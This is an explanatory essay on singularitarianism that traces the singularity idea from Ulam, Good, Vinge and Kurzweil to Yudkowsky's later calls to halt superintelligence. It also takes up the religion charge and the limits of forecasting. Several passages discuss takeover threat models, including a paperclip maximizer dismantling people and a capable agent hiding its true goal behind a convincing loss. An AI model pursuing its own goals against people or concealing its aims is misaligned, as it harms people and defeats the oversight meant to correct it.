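# Singularitarianism and the claim of an irreversible technological singularity

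## What the singularity is said to be

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point or period at which technological change, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, transforms human life beyond anything experienced before. Most accounts name artificial intelligence (AI) as the cause, though some name human brains enhanced by technology. The word "singularitarian" is used loosely for anyone who expects such a change, but strictly it covers only people who also think the change desirable and work towards it. Since 2025 some heads of AI companies have said that the singularity has already begun, while other technologists doubt that it will ever happen.

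The word "singularity" has older uses in mathematics and physics. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates the mathematical one with the function y = 1/x. As x shrinks towards zero, y grows without limit, and at zero it is undefined. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where a collapsed star has, in theory, zero volume and infinite density. The event horizon surrounds that centre and is a boundary that nothing inside it can escape, not even light. Writers on the technological singularity have drawn on both the runaway curve and the horizon that nobody can see past.

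### Origins of the idea

The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a founder of computing, about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing the way people live. He wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Kurzweil quotes the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite, and Ulam does not say whether von Neumann meant the phrase technically. The sentence also does not mention intelligent machines.

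The idea of machines that design better machines came from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one, and wrote that an "explosion" would then follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the idea its standard form, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

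Vernor Vinge, a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's earliest example of the term is his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, though he later recalled first using it on a panel the year before. In the column, he wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a point people could not see into, just as they cannot see into the middle of a black hole. He made the comparison because he thought nobody could extrapolate past that point.

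A decade later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build superhumanly intelligent computers. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single intelligent entity. People might become superhuman through close enough links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress. In Vinge's own view, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. He thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway, but objected that such a machine would not be anyone's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

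The most quoted definition of the singularity is Kurzweil's. He wrote in 2005 that it is a future period in which technological change will be so fast, and its effects so deep, that "human life will be irreversibly transformed". The claim that the singularity is irreversible comes from the word "irreversibly" in this definition. The word could mean that nobody could undo the change, that nobody could stop it once it had started, or that nobody could steer it. Kurzweil does not say in the definition which he means.

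Kurzweil based his argument on the growth of information technology, whereas Vinge had based his on the arrival of a new kind of mind. Kurzweil held that information technology grows exponentially, which means by a constant percentage per unit of time, and that even the rate of growth was rising. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite but become so high that the change would look like a rupture to people with unenhanced brains. Vinge wrote in his abstract that "the human era will be ended", but Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines in a civilisation that would still be human.

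Vinge and Kurzweil also use the word for different events. For Vinge, the creation of superhuman intelligence sets off the singularity directly. In the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, AI becomes "superintelligent" during the 2030s, and the singularity comes later, by 2045, when people can connect their brains directly to AI. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that the word is also used to mean just Good's intelligence explosion.

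Amnon Eden, a computer scientist, co-edited a volume of essays for and against the singularity. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concluded that every careful account of it combines acceleration, a discontinuity in history and superintelligence. He still found the term ambiguous because it covers both a future of superintelligent machines, which writers often portray as a catastrophe, and a future of superintelligent humans, which they usually portray as salvation.

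### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

A superintelligence is an intelligence that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early and slightly stricter version, since it has to surpass people in every intellectual activity.

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is equivalent to a human one but runs faster. By Kurzweil's arithmetic, one calendar year would be like a millennium to scientists who thought a thousand times faster than people do now. A "strongly" superhuman mind would differ in the quality of its thought, a difference Vinge found hard to describe. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

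Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. Suppose engineers build a system that can do AI research, and it finds a better design. The engineers, or the system itself, use that design to build a successor. The successor is a better researcher, so it finds the next improvement sooner, or finds one its predecessor would have missed, and the cycle repeats. An "intelligence explosion" is one hypothesised outcome, in which the cycle speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability. AI systems could also keep improving their successors but with smaller gains each round.

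### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for several different arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, sorted these arguments into three schools. For each school, he described a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
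|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; technology will shortly improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
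| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology; once technology can create greater intelligence, the two form a positive feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky himself |

Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim about prediction with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could always tell where Deep Blue would move could play chess at Deep Blue's level.

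He described the explosion using the arithmetic of a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on whether each event sets off more or fewer than one other. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further ones, the total, including the first, is ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements, and the number keeps rising until something else stops it.

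The core claims support one another. If technology speeds up its own progress, it will improve on human intelligence sooner than people would expect from the recent past. Greater intelligence would then produce better technology, including ways to increase intelligence again, which would speed up change further. A world with new kinds of minds would plausibly be stranger than one with only faster gadgets. The claims are also compatible, because none of them specifies a date, a rate of growth or a limit on what people can foresee.

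The strong claims do specify such things, and they contradict each other. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to 2099. Starting from 2007, that makes 46 doublings, a factor of about 70 trillion. The forecaster also expects smarter-than-human AI to arrive before 2099. If it does, the strong event-horizon claim implies that the forecast is worthless, because it amounts to guessing what minds beyond human understanding will do. The strong explosion claim implies that the forecast is too slow, because the doubling time comes from a period when human engineers, thinking at the speed of neurons, designed the chips. Progress would run faster once minds working at the speed of transistors took over.

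The two claims that refute the forecaster also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. One is that intelligence will surge until it nears physical limits, and the other is that the world after smarter-than-human minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. The first is a prediction about that world, so nobody could justifiably make it if the second were true.

Yudkowsky complained about writers who mash the schools together into "Singularity paste". He also saw little value in definitions with no argument behind them. An old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky could not tell from this definition what would follow if there were such a time. He thought a thesis about the singularity needs premises and a conclusion.

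### Measured trends and predictive hypotheses

Arguments for a singularity draw a conclusion about the future from premises that are partly about the past. Testing the claim therefore requires separating measured trends from predictive hypotheses. A measured trend is a series of past observations of a defined quantity, made by a stated method. A predictive hypothesis is a claim about something nobody has yet observed, and it needs premises beyond the past data.

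In Kurzweil's account of the early internet, the network had only tens of thousands of nodes (connected computers) in the mid-1980s, and their number was doubling every year. Anyone could check that trend against the counts. A forecaster in 1985 who started from 20,000 nodes and expected ten more doublings would have predicted about 20 million nodes for 1995, since ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024. Besides the counts, that forecast depends on the premise that whatever was causing the doubling would continue to cause it for ten years. Extending the premise by another ten years gives a forecast of about 20 billion nodes for 2005, or roughly three for every person then alive. The second forecast uses the same measurements but requires the premise to hold for twice as long.

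In 1993, Vinge noted that computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and largely on that basis he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. That past improvement had been measured, but the rest of his argument requires that it continue, that hardware eventually match the power of a brain, that programmers work out how to write software that makes a mind of it, and that the resulting minds build better ones.

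Vinge himself described how the runaway might never start. At a workshop in 1992, most participants estimated that machines would match the brain's raw computing power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than researchers generally believed. If the minority was right, he wrote, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion. Hardware performance would then start to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work that further improvement required.

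## Who counts as a singularitarian

Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". This definition covered anyone who held that belief, including someone who thought the singularity would be a disaster. The stricter sense, which requires working towards the singularity, came later.

The meaning of "singularitarian" narrowed once believers began to organise. In March 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians*, the announcement of a "Singularitarian" mailing list, described its members as people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible". They were to discuss specific efforts and immediate choices, and take general debate about the future elsewhere.

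Yudkowsky, who later recalled asking Plus for ownership of the word and getting it, made activism part of the definition. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) defines a singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence through technology is desirable, "and works to that end". The ending "-arian" now meant an advocate instead of a believer, and "Singularity" meant the event instead of the idea of it. Yudkowsky also graded how fully people met the activism principle, giving 25 per cent for helping when a chance came along, 50 per cent for looking for chances, and 80 per cent for planning and creating them.

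The Extropians were slow to take up the new sense. When their leading philosopher, Max More, updated the movement's lexicon, he included "singularity" but listed "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he had yet to add (More 2001). A later version used Yudkowsky's word "friend", defining a singularitarian as a "Singularity activist" or "friend of the Singularity".

Kurzweil loosened the definition again in 2005. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life. He quoted Yudkowsky's definition in an endnote but preferred his own, which doesn't require a person to work toward the singularity or have a view on whether it is desirable. Kurzweil's definition takes the forecast for granted, because a person can understand that the singularity is coming only if it is. It excludes a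 critic who has studied the idea for years and thinks it false.

Some later writers have put the forecast first. The transhumanist group Transpolitica organizes *The Singularitarian Stance* around five questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. It answers the first three by saying that AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades and would fundamentally change human existence. The last two questions are whether people could control AGI and whether they would benefit from it.

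### The Singularitarian Principles

Yudkowsky's *Principles* sets out nine principles, four of which he treated as part of the definition of a singularitarian. The other five describe what most singularitarians thought, and a singularitarian could reject any of them. The principles mix claims about the world, judgements about what is worth wanting, and rules about how to act. The table separates these three kinds.

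| Principle | Factual claim | Value | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity (definitional) | Technology can create greater-than-human intelligence; members may differ on how far it will go | None | Such differences should change little about what members do |
| Activism (definitional) | People can affect whether the singularity happens | Greater-than-human intelligence is desirable | Look for chances to bring it about, or create them |
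| Ultratechnology (definitional) | The singularity would be a natural event with technological causes | None | Keep mystical beliefs out of the engineering |
| Globalism (definitional) | None required | The singularity should be for humanity as a whole | Share the fate of the majority; treat another member's success as your own |
| Apotheosis | Endless life and growth for everyone may be possible | That future is worth hoping for | None |
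| Solidarity | Someone will eventually build a superintelligence or a superweapon | Humanity's survival matters | Create superintelligence first, and quickly |
| Intelligence | Human minds may be too limited to grasp the deepest questions | Intelligence ranks above any ideology | Drop a belief when it proves stupid |
| Independence | Organisations are useful conventions with no moral force of their own | No person or institution has authority over members | Pursue the singularity as a personal goal |
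| Nonsuppression | Bans drive dangerous technology to rogue states and terrorists | People cannot trust themselves to decide which technologies to suppress | Do not start coercive campaigns against a technology |

Under globalism, someone can be a singularitarian even if she expects superintelligence to exterminate humanity, as long as she expects to die with everyone else. Someone who hopes to be the first to copy her mind into a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind doesn't qualify, even though she is working towards the same event. Yudkowsky compared the word to "libertarian", since a libertarian may want liberty for entirely selfish reasons but has to advocate it for everyone.

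The advice to hurry comes from the Solidarity principle, and the argument for it rests mostly on factual claims. Yudkowsky thought that if humanity survived long enough, someone would build either a superintelligence or a weapon that could destroy civilisation. He thought the most likely weapon was nanotechnology, the engineering of machines at the scale of molecules. He believed no safeguard would last for ever, so people could choose only which came first. He preferred superintelligence because an intelligence can have a conscience. He also argued that more people would die during any delay, and put the world's deaths at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year.

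The argument for speed is weak where it relies on conscience, because an intelligence that can have a conscience may still lack one. The argument depends on the first superintelligence being safer than the weapons that might otherwise be developed before it. Yudkowsky wrote that people could rely on it "not being blindly destructive", but it could also destroy people deliberately in pursuit of its own goals.

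He opposed banning or regulating even dangerous technologies, including nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a short, planetwide war. He argued that if democracies stopped work, less scrupulous developers would carry on. He also argued that fear of one technology would spread to others, so a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for a law against AI. Some futurists feared AI and loved nanotechnology while others felt the reverse, so he expected the two groups to spend their time sabotaging each other.

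### From hastening superintelligence to opposing it

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, intending to build superintelligent AI soon. Within about eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. He turned to the problem of "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to have goals that are good for people.

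The *Principles*, which he revised in April 2001, show him partway through this change. He wrote that he had once been sure a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical. He still thought it probably would be, but he no longer knew whether its ethics would look like kindness to a human being. Yet he left in the call for speed and a passage about a "Shiva-Singularity", in which superintelligence is certain to exterminate humanity. He thought even that might be a goal people could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

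Eliezer Yudkowsky eventually gave up the belief that greater intelligence brings better values. In the *Principles* he had called intelligence "the essence of morality". In a 2016 interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan asked him whether superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would realise that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky answered that a choice can be stupid if it serves an agent's goals badly, but that final goals cannot be stupid. His example was a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that prefers whichever outcome contains more paperclips. Such a machine makes no mistake in reasoning when it takes people apart for their atoms, and more intelligence would only make it better at producing paperclips. He concluded that outcomes "are not good by default", though he thought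 hard work could make them good.

The movement became better known while Yudkowsky was changing his mind. The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, with Kurzweil's involvement, and ran the conference every year until 2012. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which opened in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It is not an accredited university. It aimed to prepare leaders for accelerating change, so it suited singularitarians in Kurzweil's sense more than in Yudkowsky's. In late 2012 the institute sold the Summit and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and by the time of the interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky had stopped using the word "singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

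After Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI, he did not at first oppose building it. In 2011 he told an interviewer that self-improving AI was still the best way to secure humanity's future. He was then looking for mathematics that would let designers know such a system would keep its original goals. In 2016 he imagined an isolated research project on an island and doubted that any law could delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

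By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI models, enforced by air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. The following year MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they ask governments to agree to prevent anyone from building one. MIRI holds that no one should build superintelligence until people know how to do so safely.

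This position reverses both Nonsuppression and the call for speed. The old objection that outlawing a technology leaves it only to outlaws now applies to Yudkowsky's own proposal. He answers that the agreement must cover the whole world and that its members must be willing to enforce it on countries that don't join. That meets the objection only if enough governments would actually enforce it.

### Hard cases

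Vinge, for example, both expected the singularity and feared it. In 1993 he described it as a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and asked whether people could avoid it or at least guide it. He counts as a singularitarian under Plus's definition but not under Yudkowsky's, because he forecast the event and looked for ways to survive it but did not campaign for it.

Yudkowsky is harder to place under the definition he wrote in 2000. He expects superintelligent AI to be built unless governments stop it, and he works to stop it. But the *Principles* cover any technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence, including by altering human brains. He still comes close to the definition because he now favours enhancing human intelligence as a safer route.

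The head of an AI laboratory who is building towards superintelligence but dislikes the label can still count as a singularitarian, because the strict definition concerns what people believe and do. If he thinks superintelligence would be good for humanity, he probably qualifies. Yudkowsky's principle of globalism could still exclude him, because it rules out anyone who would count a singularity produced by somebody else as a failure, and the head of a company in a race might well see it that way. His reasons matter too. Some developers say they build advanced AI because others will build it anyway, and less carefully. A laboratory head who held only that view, and would prefer that nobody built it, would be working towards the singularity without thinking it desirable.

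A forecaster with no moral view is a singularitarian only in the loose sense. When Horgan asked whether Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, believed in the singularity, she compared the question to asking whether someone "believed in" robotic trucking. She was confident that driverless trucks would replace human drivers and equally confident that there would be an intelligence explosion "if nothing really weird happens", but she was less sure of the other ideas people attach to the word "singularity". She didn't say whether an intelligence explosion would be good, and the *Principles* expressly exclude people who merely think the singularity possible or probable.

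### The charge that it is a religion

The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special issue on the singularity in June 2008. The title of its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, refers to the belief of many evangelical Christians that Jesus will carry the faithful to heaven at the end of days. The editors had looked for experts in relevant fields, and most they chose had neither publicly endorsed nor rejected the singularity.

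In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and credited the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod with the phrase "the rapture for nerds". Horgan wrote that a longing for transcendence was understandable in a world facing terrorism, poverty and climate change, but that scientists and engineers should be solving those problems instead of indulging in escapist fantasies. In a later blog post for *Scientific American*, *Singularity Schtick*, he called the movement a cult.

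The singularitarians' own writing contains plenty of evidence for the resemblance to religion. The Apotheosis principle offers hope of life "without bound, without end", and in it Yudkowsky described himself as working to end death, poverty and tyranny permanently. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a dialogue in which Bill Gates tells Kurzweil that his optimism is "almost a religious faith". Kurzweil replies that "we need a new religion", though without a charismatic leader. Asked whether there is a God in it, he answers, "Not yet, but there will be", because he expects intelligence to spread through the universe until it wakes up.

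In Christian accounts of the end times, God has already decided the outcome, whereas Yudkowsky's singularity happens only if people cause it, and it may go badly or never happen. He asked anyone who regarded it as Armageddon, or as humanity's destiny, to keep that belief separate from the technical work. He also denied that he or his institute had any authority over other singularitarians. The comparison worried him from early on. In a 1996 mailing-list message, quoted in a reply by another subscriber, Twirlip of Greymist, he urged fellow promoters to avoid the word "Extropian" because they were presenting an idea, "not the cult phenomenon".

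The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more political version of the charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), named for the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They treat these as overlapping movements with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the movements' promises of utopia and warnings of apocalypse drive the race to build AGI and divert attention from the harm that AI systems already do. Historians could test this claim about who funds and builds AI, and why, against what those people have written and funded. But the movements' shared roots don't show what any one member wants. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both belong to the bundle, yet Yudkowsky wants to ban the development of superhuman AI, which Kurzweil looks forward to.

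The writer George Gilder described Kurzweil's ideas as a substitute for lost religious belief. Kurzweil replied that he could see why, but that he had begun studying technological trends to time his inventions and had only later thought about death and the purpose of life. He concluded that being a singularitarian was "not a matter of faith but one of understanding". His account of his motives may be accurate, but neither it nor Horgan's account is evidence about whether his forecast is correct.

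Yudkowsky replies that people's motives for expecting a singularity don't show whether it will happen. His 2007 essay on the schools of singularity thought added a mock fourth school, "Apocalyptism", for people who have heard only that some "crazy nerds" expect something huge to happen and who dismiss it as "geek religion". These people have no specific thesis to examine. In the 2016 interview, he told Horgan that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Whether a self-improving AI would set off an intelligence explosion depends on facts about algorithms, and some people would be escapists either way.

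Probability theory supports him here. Suppose a person gives the singularity a 20 per cent chance and then learns that most of its believers long for transcendence. If 90 per cent of believers would feel that longing whether or not the singularity was coming, the discovery is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 20 per cent. If 90 per cent would feel it when the singularity was not coming and 80 per cent when it was, the estimate should fall only to about 18 per cent.

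Evidence about people's motives can weaken their testimony. Someone who takes the singularity seriously mainly because clever people believe in it should take it less seriously on learning that those people would have believed in it whatever the evidence. Motive can also suggest where to look for errors. Kurzweil hoped to live until medicine could extend life indefinitely, which is a good reason to check whether his data support his dates, but doesn't replace that check. Sceptics can have motives too. Yudkowsky thinks many people reject the idea because they feel that ordinary life will last for ever. Wishful thinking might explain Kurzweil's optimism, but it is a poor explanation for Yudkowsky's current belief that everyone will die.

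Horgan's complaint about distraction also depends on the forecast. Yudkowsky accepted that if no intelligence explosion is coming, the world has lost some mosquito nets that donors could have bought to prevent malaria instead of funding his institute. If one is coming and nobody has prepared, the children saved by those nets will die anyway. Deciding where the money should go requires estimating which outcome is more likely.

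Other versions of the charge that singularitarianism is a religion do bear on whether its forecast is true. The AI researcher and logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-authors asked whether belief in the singularity is a kind of faith. They started from the New Testament's description of faith as being certain of what we do not see, and applied it to claims about momentous things that are still invisible (Bringsjord 2011). A prediction of a singularity within some stated period is such a claim, but so is any forecast of a great event, and a forecaster can answer the charge with good enough evidence.

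Horgan also had a scientific argument, which *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, summarises. Neuroscientists have not worked out the "neural code", the rules by which brain activity carries thoughts and memories, and each person's code may be unique, which would make copying a mind into a computer extremely difficult. This is a serious objection to the merger of brains and machines that Kurzweil expects, but a weaker one to an intelligence explosion in AI, because engineers may be able to build an intelligent machine without copying a brain. Yudkowsky told Horgan that he expected the first strong AIs to draw no more on neuroscience than the first aeroplanes drew on the look of birds.

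## The event horizon as a limit on prediction

In physics, singularities and event horizons are concepts from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) describes a singularity as a breakdown in the structure of spacetime. Under the most widely accepted definition, there is a singularity if a path through spacetime ends after a finite length and cannot be extended. The curvature may also grow without limit along the path. Many physicists conclude that the theory's equations no longer describe nature at that point, though others think singularities could lead to new physics.

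At the event horizon, by contrast, the equations work normally. For a black hole that does not rotate, the horizon is a sphere whose radius is proportional to the hole's mass, about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun. Inside it, every path leads further in. Gravity would tear an astronaut apart before she reached the horizon of a small black hole, because it would pull much harder on her feet than on her head. At the horizon of a very large one, that difference is slight, and she would cross without noticing. She could not detect the crossing with any local measurement, because the horizon's exact position depends on what falls in later.

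Because nothing gets out of a black hole, people outside cannot see in and travellers cannot come back. In history, an event can be unpredictable without being irreversible, or the reverse. A house fire is easy to foresee once the curtains are alight but cannot be undone, while a coin toss is unpredictable but anyone can turn the coin over again. Vinge's argument about prediction depends only on the claim that people cannot see past the singularity, not on whether they could come back from it.

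The horizon is an imperfect model even for the claim about seeing. It blocks light, but physicists can still calculate what would happen to the astronaut after she crossed, because their equations fail only at the centre. Forecasters never receive light from the future and have always had to rely on theory. A real barrier to forecasting would therefore have to be a point where their theories stop working, which is closer to a singularity than to a horizon. Vinge explained in 1998 that he had liked the word "singularity" because it suggested "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to replace it. He did not mean that anything would become infinite.

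Unlike a black hole's horizon, a historical horizon also has no equation that gives its position. If people could cross one without noticing, as the astronaut does, nobody could tell by observation at the time whether they had crossed it.

### Vinge's argument

In 1993 Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to put their wildest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable soon. The argument for such a wall has two premises and a conclusion:

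- Minds greater than human will drive events.
- To predict what a mind will choose, one must be at least as intelligent as that mind.
- So nobody with a human mind can predict events once greater minds exist.

Vinge's assertion that greater minds would drive progress does not follow from their intelligence alone. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1998 that Richard Feynman, despite his intelligence, never ran for president. Very intelligent beings may lack the wish or the ability to run everything people care about, and they may want things that people do not compete for, much as humans and bacteria flourish on the same planet. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster, though he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might stay behind.

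The premise about matching intelligence comes from Yudkowsky's 2007 statement of the strong form of Vinge's position. Vinge himself relied more on an analogy, which More quotes in full in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to 1997, someone could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that people would understand the world after the singularity no better than the goldfish understands ours.

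This analogy concerns understanding more than prediction. Twain could not have predicted the world of 1997, but he could have understood it if someone had explained it to him. If being unable to predict the details were enough to make a singularity, the twentieth century would have been one for Twain. Vinge expected the singularity to bring something new, a world that people could not understand even if someone explained it.

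### The chess test

The premise about matching intelligence is partly right, as a chess example shows. A club player watching a friend of her own strength play the world champion cannot reliably predict the champion's next move, as in Yudkowsky's example of Deep Blue, but she can almost always predict the winner correctly.

The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, can quantify her confidence. If one player is rated D points above another, the weaker player's expected share of the game points is 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)). For equal players, the share is one half, so an onlooker can only guess who will win. For a gap of 1,000 rating points, roughly that between a good club player and a world champion, the share is about 0.3 per cent, or three points in a thousand games. The onlooker can't predict the champion's moves because the champion is so much more skilled, but that same difference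 in skill makes the result nearly certain.

The premise therefore holds for exact sequences of choices but not for outcomes. Vinge's conclusion depends on it holding for outcomes too, because people who worry about the future mostly want to know whether they will be alive and prosperous, and rarely which design a machine will choose for its next processor.

The onlooker relies on the players' ratings and on knowing that the champion wants to win, and a forecaster of superhuman AI may have no equivalent of either. Ratings summarise thousands of past games, but nobody has a record of past encounters with superintelligences. If the champion had secretly agreed to lose, the onlooker would confidently forecast the wrong result, and his skill would help him make the loss look real. A forecaster who knew that a superintelligence was far more capable than people, but didn't know what it was trying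 to do, could infer that it would probably achieve its goal but could not say what the outcome would be.

### The 1998 discussion

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and a two-week open debate followed on the Extropians' mailing list. This group objected most often to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas he was used to people doubting that a machine could ever equal a human mind.

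Several critics argued that known constraints would still apply. Nielsen distinguished prediction from certainty. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving him a very high probability. Similarly, the laws of physics let people rule out some futures. Nothing seems able to send a signal faster than light, and quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Computer scientists have also proved that certain problems have no efficient solution, however clever the solver.

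Physical limits such as the speed of light allow definite forecasts. If a superintelligence arose on Earth in 2045, nothing it did could affect the centre of the galaxy, about 26,000 light years away, before roughly the year 28,000. But Nielsen conceded that the constraints he could name were not the interesting ones. They leave open almost everything that could happen on Earth, and he was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

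Economics and natural selection might allow further predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if several independent agents compete, some of their behaviour should be predictable from economic rationality, whatever their intelligence. Selection can also allow a forecast without any knowledge of what the agents are thinking. Suppose one kind of mind doubles its numbers every year and another every two years. If they start with equal numbers, the faster-growing kind will be 1,024 times as common after twenty years.

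These arguments assume competition, and Bostrom himself suspected there might be only one dominant agent. Yudkowsky, who was still eager for the singularity at the time, went further. He asked whether superhuman minds would have conflicting goals or limited resources, or even be separate agents, and he thought neither evolution nor game theory would survive in the form people know. He did not show that they would fail, but the forecasts from economics do lose their basis if a single system controls everything, because it has no rivals to outcompete it.

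Bostrom also suggested forecasting from goals. People will build the first superintelligence, so it should have values they chose unless they make a serious mistake. A forecaster could list the values its builders might plausibly hold and predict that the world would settle into whatever state best satisfied one of them. This relies on knowledge of goals, which is also what makes the chess onlooker confident, but it depends heavily on the builders making no serious mistake. Even knowing the right goal, Bostrom noted, people might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter achieves it, or to imagine what living in that world would be like.

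Hanson criticised the goldfish analogy. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and sciences of mind, and can describe many minds unlike their own. Groups of people also already understand things that no individual does. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp boundary. Another participant, Hal Finney, thought that the analogy with lower animals proved less than its users supposed. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but its crude model of people as large animals to avoid predicts the human behaviour that matters to it well enough to keep it alive.

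Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds, at least in general terms. He still intuitively favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more moderate picture plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a person and would make decisions using extraordinarily good intuitions from a vast unconscious organisation. He reduced his position to saying that superhuman intelligence might plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

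In a reply on the mailing list, Hanson accepted that wording and concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". This milder claim is much easier to defend, but it no longer gives a reason to stop forecasting at a particular date. Hanson thought the remaining disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that their descendants might become very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving technology, but Vinge was suggesting that the same change could take only a few years, and Hanson wanted an analysis that supported this speed. Hanson had also complained that "unknowable" had become a mental block, and that some of Vinge's admirers rebuked people for even trying to speculate. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation himself, and that it would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition turned out to be slow.

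### Promising abundance beyond the horizon

Bostrom also noticed that radical unpredictability would undercut singularitarianism itself. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they could not tell which present actions would help bring it about in a desirable way, so they would have no reason to try. They also could not promise that it would be pleasant. Kurzweil does promise this, and according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects a world without poverty, disease or want.

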